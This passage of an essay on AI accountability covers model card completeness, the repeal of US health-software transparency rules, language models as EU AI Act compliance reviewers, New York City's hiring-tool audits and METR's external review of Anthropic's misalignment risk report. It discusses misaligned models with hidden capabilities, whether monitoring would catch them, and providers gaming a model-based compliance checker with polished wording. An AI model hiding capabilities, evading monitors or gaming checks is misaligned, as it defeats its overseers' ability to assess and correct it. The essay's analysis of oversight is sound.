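The instruction needs evidence too. Suppose 80 of the 108 wrongly rejected second-language applicants scored between 40 and 59, as did 40 of the 60 wrongly rejected native speakers. Suppose also that recruiters reviewed these CVs in a trial, mixed with those of unqualified people, and reversed 72 of the 80 rejections and 36 of the 40. That would leave 36 wrongful rejections among second-language applicants (6%) and 24 among native speakers (4%). The gap would fall to 2 points, with a one-sided upper bound of about 4.1, which is within the 5-point tolerance in the bias profile.

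An employer can follow this instruction without knowing anyone's first language, whereas advice to "take extra care with second-language applicants" would require it to record who they were. It can also decide whether the benefit justifies the extra work. If it expects 200 qualified second-language applicants a year, reading 15% of all the CVs it receives should cut wrongful rejections among them from about 36 to 12.

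Precise figures can mislead a deployer whose applicants differ from those in the test, so the same entry should state the test conditions. Missing evidence needs an entry too. For example, the provider might write that it tested the system with 11 blind applicants, too few to estimate an error rate, and that two of them could not use the upload page. It would then instruct deployers to accept CVs by email.

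### How complete published documentation is

Few published documents come close to this. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Most heavily downloaded models had a card, but the cards varied widely in how informative they were. Sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete, according to the summary of that study in *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for software that writes such cards.

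*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined a much smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them. The share looks higher than in the earlier study, but the two results are hard to compare because a card can mention one accuracy figure without having a proper evaluation section. Developers seem readier to publish a score than to say where a model should not be used, since only about 60% of the cards listed out-of-scope uses. About 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the reasons for a model's outputs.

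Liang and colleagues also tested whether documenting a model increases its downloads. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that adding the cards was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. This gives developers some reason to write cards, but it does not show that people used the models more carefully.

Documentation is often incomplete even for medical devices, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them and publishes a summary for each. A 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* covered 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their age. At most about 25 of the 692 summaries could therefore have given results by race.

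In a 2025 *JAMA Network Open* study of 903 devices, Windecker and colleagues looked more directly at results by group. They found a clinical performance study for 505 of the devices. Of these studies, 28.7% provided data by sex and 23.2% addressed age groups, or 16% and 13% of all the devices. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more than the public summaries contain, but a hospital choosing between two devices has only the summaries.

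### The American rule on health software

US regulation briefly gave hospitals a right to much of this information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

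In December 2023 ONC finalized the HTI-1 rule, which covered predictive tools supplied with certified software, such as an alert for sepsis. From January 2025 developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and maintenance plans. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the tool's output, its out-of-scope uses and whether it used demographic data or information about patients' social circumstances.

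Developers had to describe how they had tried to reduce bias, report measures of fairness and validity on test data, and explain how they would monitor both after release. Like the EU Act, the rule set no pass mark. It aimed to let users judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Seeing a tool's output listed next to its intended use could help a hospital notice label bias, as in the tool that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools.

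In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The model card requirements had applied for less than a year, which left little time to demonstrate their utility.

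ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the rule was much less sweeping than the proposal. It removed only 14 criteria, but ONC kept the proposed AI changes, ending both the source attributes and the risk management duty from 28 December 2026.

Nonalgorithmic summarises the reasons on both sides. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. These staff could use the attributes to question a developer before buying and check its promises afterwards.

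ONC's point about clinicians is a good argument against putting the information on a doctor's screen, but a much weaker one against giving it to the hospital at all, and ONC could have kept that part. The savings do not settle the matter either, because the $1.55 billion that Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* is the present value of savings from the whole rule, continuing indefinitely, and the cost of the model cards cannot be worked out from it. The EHR Association (2026), which represents software developers, welcomed several of ONC's changes in general terms without mentioning the cards.

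The other safeguards that ONC named leave gaps. Many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review. The nondiscrimination rule, as the health department adopted it in 2024, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use traits such as race or sex. HTI-1 required developers to provide that information, so removing the requirement makes it harder for hospitals to comply.

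Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer people to read the answers. Developers may also have to complete a different questionnaire for each customer, which would reduce the savings.

A hospital can learn a lot about a tool by keeping its own record of how often staff overrule it. In a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted approval for treatments, for example, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, which raised the overall approval rate to 84%.

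### Language models as reviewers of documentation

Reading all this documentation is expensive. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 to assess one system under the AI Act. Companies are experimenting with language models to do the work, and the paper tests how closely such models agree with people.

Because almost no technical documentation is public, the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts about invented high-risk systems. The excerpts covered eight uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and five Articles of the Act, including those on risk management, data and accuracy. The researchers tried to make a third of the excerpts compliant and put violations in the rest. Six people with legal training rated the excerpts from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), with three people rating each excerpt.

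The experts often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One excerpt about risk management for credit scoring received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two raters, one unusually strict and one unusually lenient. Without them, agreement would have been 0.786.

Ten language models rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model with the experts' median rating using weighted kappa:

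κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the ratings ÷ average squared difference expected by chance).

Squaring means that a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Five of the ten models show the range:

| Model | Agreement with the experts (κ) | Average difference from the experts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 |
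| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. This does not show that it judges better than a lawyer, because a median evens out differences between raters and is easier to match than any one rater's scores. All ten models are at least a year old, so current models may do better.

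Five of the ten models were more lenient than the experts, giving ratings that were 0.24 to 0.74 points higher on average, while the other five gave slightly lower ratings. The most lenient was o3 mini, which rated 65 excerpts more leniently than the experts did and only two more strictly. A company that used it to check its own file would often get false reassurance. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical reduced its leniency, but it then matched the experts less well on every other measure.

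The bigger limitation is that both the models and the experts judged only a text. Marino and colleagues warn that a provider could polish its wording until it passes a model's check, without improving the system. Language models are safer to use for finding omissions, such as a group that appears in the bias profile but not in the results. Someone still has to compare the figures with the signed test reports, because a model that reads only the documentation cannot verify that anyone ran the tests.

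## Outside checks on the developer's evidence

Under the EU AI Act, someone who works for the provider will usually be the one to compare its figures with its test reports. For most uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration that the system complies and puts it on the market. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's duties for high-risk systems as mainly self-regulatory and contrasts them with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to have an independent audit every year.

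Biometrics is the main exception on the list. If the provider of a face recognition system has not fully applied harmonised standards, it must have the system assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to do such assessments. Many medical devices that use AI also need a notified body's approval under product law.

### Access, independence and power

An outside check is most useful when the checker can see the evidence, has no stake in the outcome and can act on a bad result. None of the usual checkers fully meets all three conditions.

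| Checker | What it can see | Stake in the result | What it can do about a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Everything about its own system | It wants to sell the system | Repair or withhold the system |
| A notified body | The documentation, the data and, if necessary, the model | The provider chooses it and pays its fees | Refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| A private auditor | Whatever the client supplies | The client pays and may hire it again | Report the failure, often only to the client |
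| A market surveillance authority | The documentation and data, and in some cases the source code | No commercial stake | Fine the provider or order the system off the market |

Self-assessment is quick, and the provider already has the data and the expertise. Fines should also discourage false declarations, but only if authorities inspect often enough. Suppose a proper test costs €100,000 and skipping it risks a fine of €1 million. If an authority inspects one provider in fifty and always spots a missing test, the expected fine is €20,000, so skipping the test is cheaper.

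### What New York City's audit measures

Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless a private auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. Under the city's rules, the auditor cannot have helped to build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, though it can charge for the audit.

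The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool selects people, the ratios compare selection rates. If it only gives scores, they compare scoring rates:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ people in the group.

The rates at which men and women score above the median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 of the men and 240 of the women score above the median. The scoring rates are 52% and 48%, and the impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews the 100 highest scorers and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% and 6%, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

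The audit also omits age and disability, so it would miss the CV tool's errors on older applicants. It does not measure how often the tool rejects qualified people. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer may exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as it discloses the choice. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.43 and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant could then cite that ratio in a discrimination claim.

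In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe problems with the required data, the groups covered and the metrics. They work for the auditing firm Eticas.ai and encountered these problems while building software to run the city's tests.

### Who is exempt and who publishes

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the score at 30%, and an interview and a work sample at 35% each, is therefore exempt. So is one whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, even if in practice they nearly always follow it. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out.

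A covered employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown, and the rates and ratios. It must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of only 19 in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers, or 4.6%. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe this as only 5% of employers posting "required reports". This overstates the evidence, because some of the other 373 employers may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way that exempts them. Outsiders cannot distinguish these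 employers from those breaking the law, which is what the title *Null Compliance* refers to.

Employers with bad results have a reason to stay silent. The city can fine them only if it finds out, up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts separately, so a year of illegal use could in theory cost almost $550,000.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the department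 had found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. It could not rely on complaints to find these employers, because applicants rarely complain about software they don't know an employer has used. A regulator could instead ask vendors for lists of their New York customers, but Local Law 144 places no duties on vendors.

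The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city has also passed Local Law 25 of 2026 (New York City Council, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*), which orders research into how algorithmic tools affect employees. Better enforcement would lead to more published audits, but they would still measure only what the rules require. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis that found missing demographic data, opaque methods and unsuitable metrics among 116 filed audits.

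### Components that pass alone and fail together

An employer may buy CV text-extraction software from one company and a ranking model from another, then set the cut-off itself. An audit of "the tool" assumes that all of this is one product. Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed research on such supply chains, along with the EU, New York City and Colorado laws. They ran no experiments, but simple arithmetic shows how the problem can arise.

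Small gaps between groups can multiply across components. Suppose the extraction software passes on every CV from group A and 85% of those from group B, and the ranking model then recommends 40% of the CVs it receives from A and 34% of those from B. Each component has an impact ratio of 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. Together they recommend 40% of all CVs from A and 28.9% of those from B, a ratio of 0.72, which fails it.

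Two components can also discriminate together when neither shows a gap between groups in its own test. Suppose the extraction software loses one field in 25% of CVs from both groups. In group A it loses the postal address. In group B it loses the work history, because many people in B worked abroad and list their jobs in an unfamiliar format. The ranking model recommends half of each group when tested on complete CVs. But it rejects every CV without a work history, so in use it recommends 50% of group A and only 37.5% of group B.

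No one in the chain sees all of this. Vendors know their own components but not how employers combine them, while employers choose the settings but can't inspect the models. Job platforms may hold the applicant data an audit needs, with no duty to share it. Local Law 144 still puts every duty on the employer. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

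They conclude that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong, because an employer can send matched CVs through its own finished process and compare the decisions without seeing any vendor's code. This would reveal the gap between 50% and 37.5% if the test CVs included the unfamiliar format.

Finding the cause is harder. The employer could type the extracted fields by hand, feed them to the ranking model and see whether the gap disappears, but it may be unable to run the components separately without the vendors' permission. Without a record of versions, it also may not know which versions produced an old decision. Sharma and Molamohammadi therefore recommend that vendors log their updates and employers log their settings.

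Repairs can stall even after someone finds the cause, because the employer is legally responsible for the outcome but cannot change the vendor's model. Contracts can deal with this by stating who must fix which fault, by when and at whose expense. Sharma and Molamohammadi also want audits at least quarterly and after any major update. Quarterly audits would be expensive for a small employer, but rerunning a fixed set of matched CVs after each update would cost little and catch many of the same changes.

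### New audit laws in California and Illinois

Laws that require AI audits depend on competent auditors, but until recently nobody in the United States needed a licence to call themselves an AI auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that start to change this in California. Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards and procedures. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that AB 1405 bans anyone who is not registered from offering or carrying out AI audits.

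The ban should keep out firms that sell a certificate after a brief look at the paperwork. But if the state defines an audit broadly, a registration duty suited to commercial auditors could also burden research like that of Buolamwini and Gebru, who had no client and tested the face services as ordinary customers.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law also covers the auditor's access, how long records must be kept and what the developer publishes. These audits concern catastrophic risks, so an employer cannot use them to find out whether a hiring tool built on such a model treats older applicants fairly. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

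The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois and California bills, compares the new auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputation on every set of accounts they sign. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts. But the threat to the firm's reputation did not stop it from signing them. Accountants also have detailed common standards, whereas the coalition describes the NIST framework, which is voluntary, as the only generally recognised one for AI risk. In Illinois, the developer writes its own safety framework, so an auditor who only confirms that the developer followed it could approve a weak framework.

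### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some developers already voluntarily let outsiders review their evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Among other claims, it argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment across all situations was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

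METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced models, published its assessment on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, giving much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

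The reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters because limited capability stops being reassuring as models improve. Doubts about the methods matter too, since a finding of "low risk" is informative only if a higher risk would probably have produced a different finding. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and the method gives a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it also gives a "low" result 80% of the time when the risk is high, the finding raises the reader's confidence only to 83%. If it does so just 20% of the time, confidence rises to 95%.

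Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

METR now has much better access. Five days before the review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company also said evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

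The first results, on 5 November, showed that the public may not see the evidence that outside reviewers get through this kind of access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check how METR weighed it. METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

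On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outside judgement on such a threshold is valuable because the developer wrote it and has a commercial reason to find its models still below it.

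Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its staff are socially close to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR itself disclosed the social ties and the fact that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

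METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. An evaluator that simply approved its host's claims would be unlikely to have published that finding or the October review. But METR's willingness to criticise does not give it the power to delay a release or demand a repair. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could say so publicly but would then know little more than anyone else. A legal right of access, as in Illinois, would make METR less dependent on Anthropic.

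### Bias laundering

Better access and stronger powers will not help an auditor who asks the wrong question. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn of "bias laundering", which can happen even when nobody hides anything. An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn that choice into a technical target, and an audit of how well the system meets the target then makes the original choice look authoritative.

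A fixed audit could have badly misjudged the health tool that predicted cost instead of need. The tool selected too few Black patients for how ill they were, but an audit like New York City's would have shown it favouring them. Black people made up about 12% of the patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study and 17.7% of those the tool selected automatically. If the tool selected 3% of patients overall, the selection rates were about 4.3% for Black patients and 2.8% for white patients, which would have given white patients an impact ratio of 0.65.

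Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that audits also ask four questions:

- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contract?
- Who gets the benefits, and who bears the errors and the work of correcting them?
- Who can contest a decision, and will they get a timely remedy?

The first question would have forced the health tool's developers to justify their choice of label.

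Ragnedda and Ruiu's proposal largely avoids the objection that auditors have no mandate to decide policy, because an auditor can record who chose an objective and on what grounds without overruling the choice. For example, a city council may choose to investigate welfare fraud more aggressively, and an auditor has no better claim than the voters to say it shouldn't. Ragnedda and Ruiu also suggest adding the questions to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews, so the proposal wouldn't require a new agency.

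Another reply is that audits can expose a bad objective as well as hide one. Obermeyer and colleagues, who found the health tool's fault, were outsiders with unusually good access. The risk of laundering is therefore greatest when a law fixes a narrow measure in advance and the auditor sees nothing else.

The four questions could also become a formality, because a provider can write a persuasive paragraph about why it chose its target, just as it can about its metrics. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected people to have a say in a system's objectives before anyone uses it, whereas the EU Act's recitals encourage involving them in impact assessments only "where appropriate". Patients could have warned the health tool's developers about the cost label, but the developers might not have changed a profitable product in response unless a buyer or regulator could have refused it.
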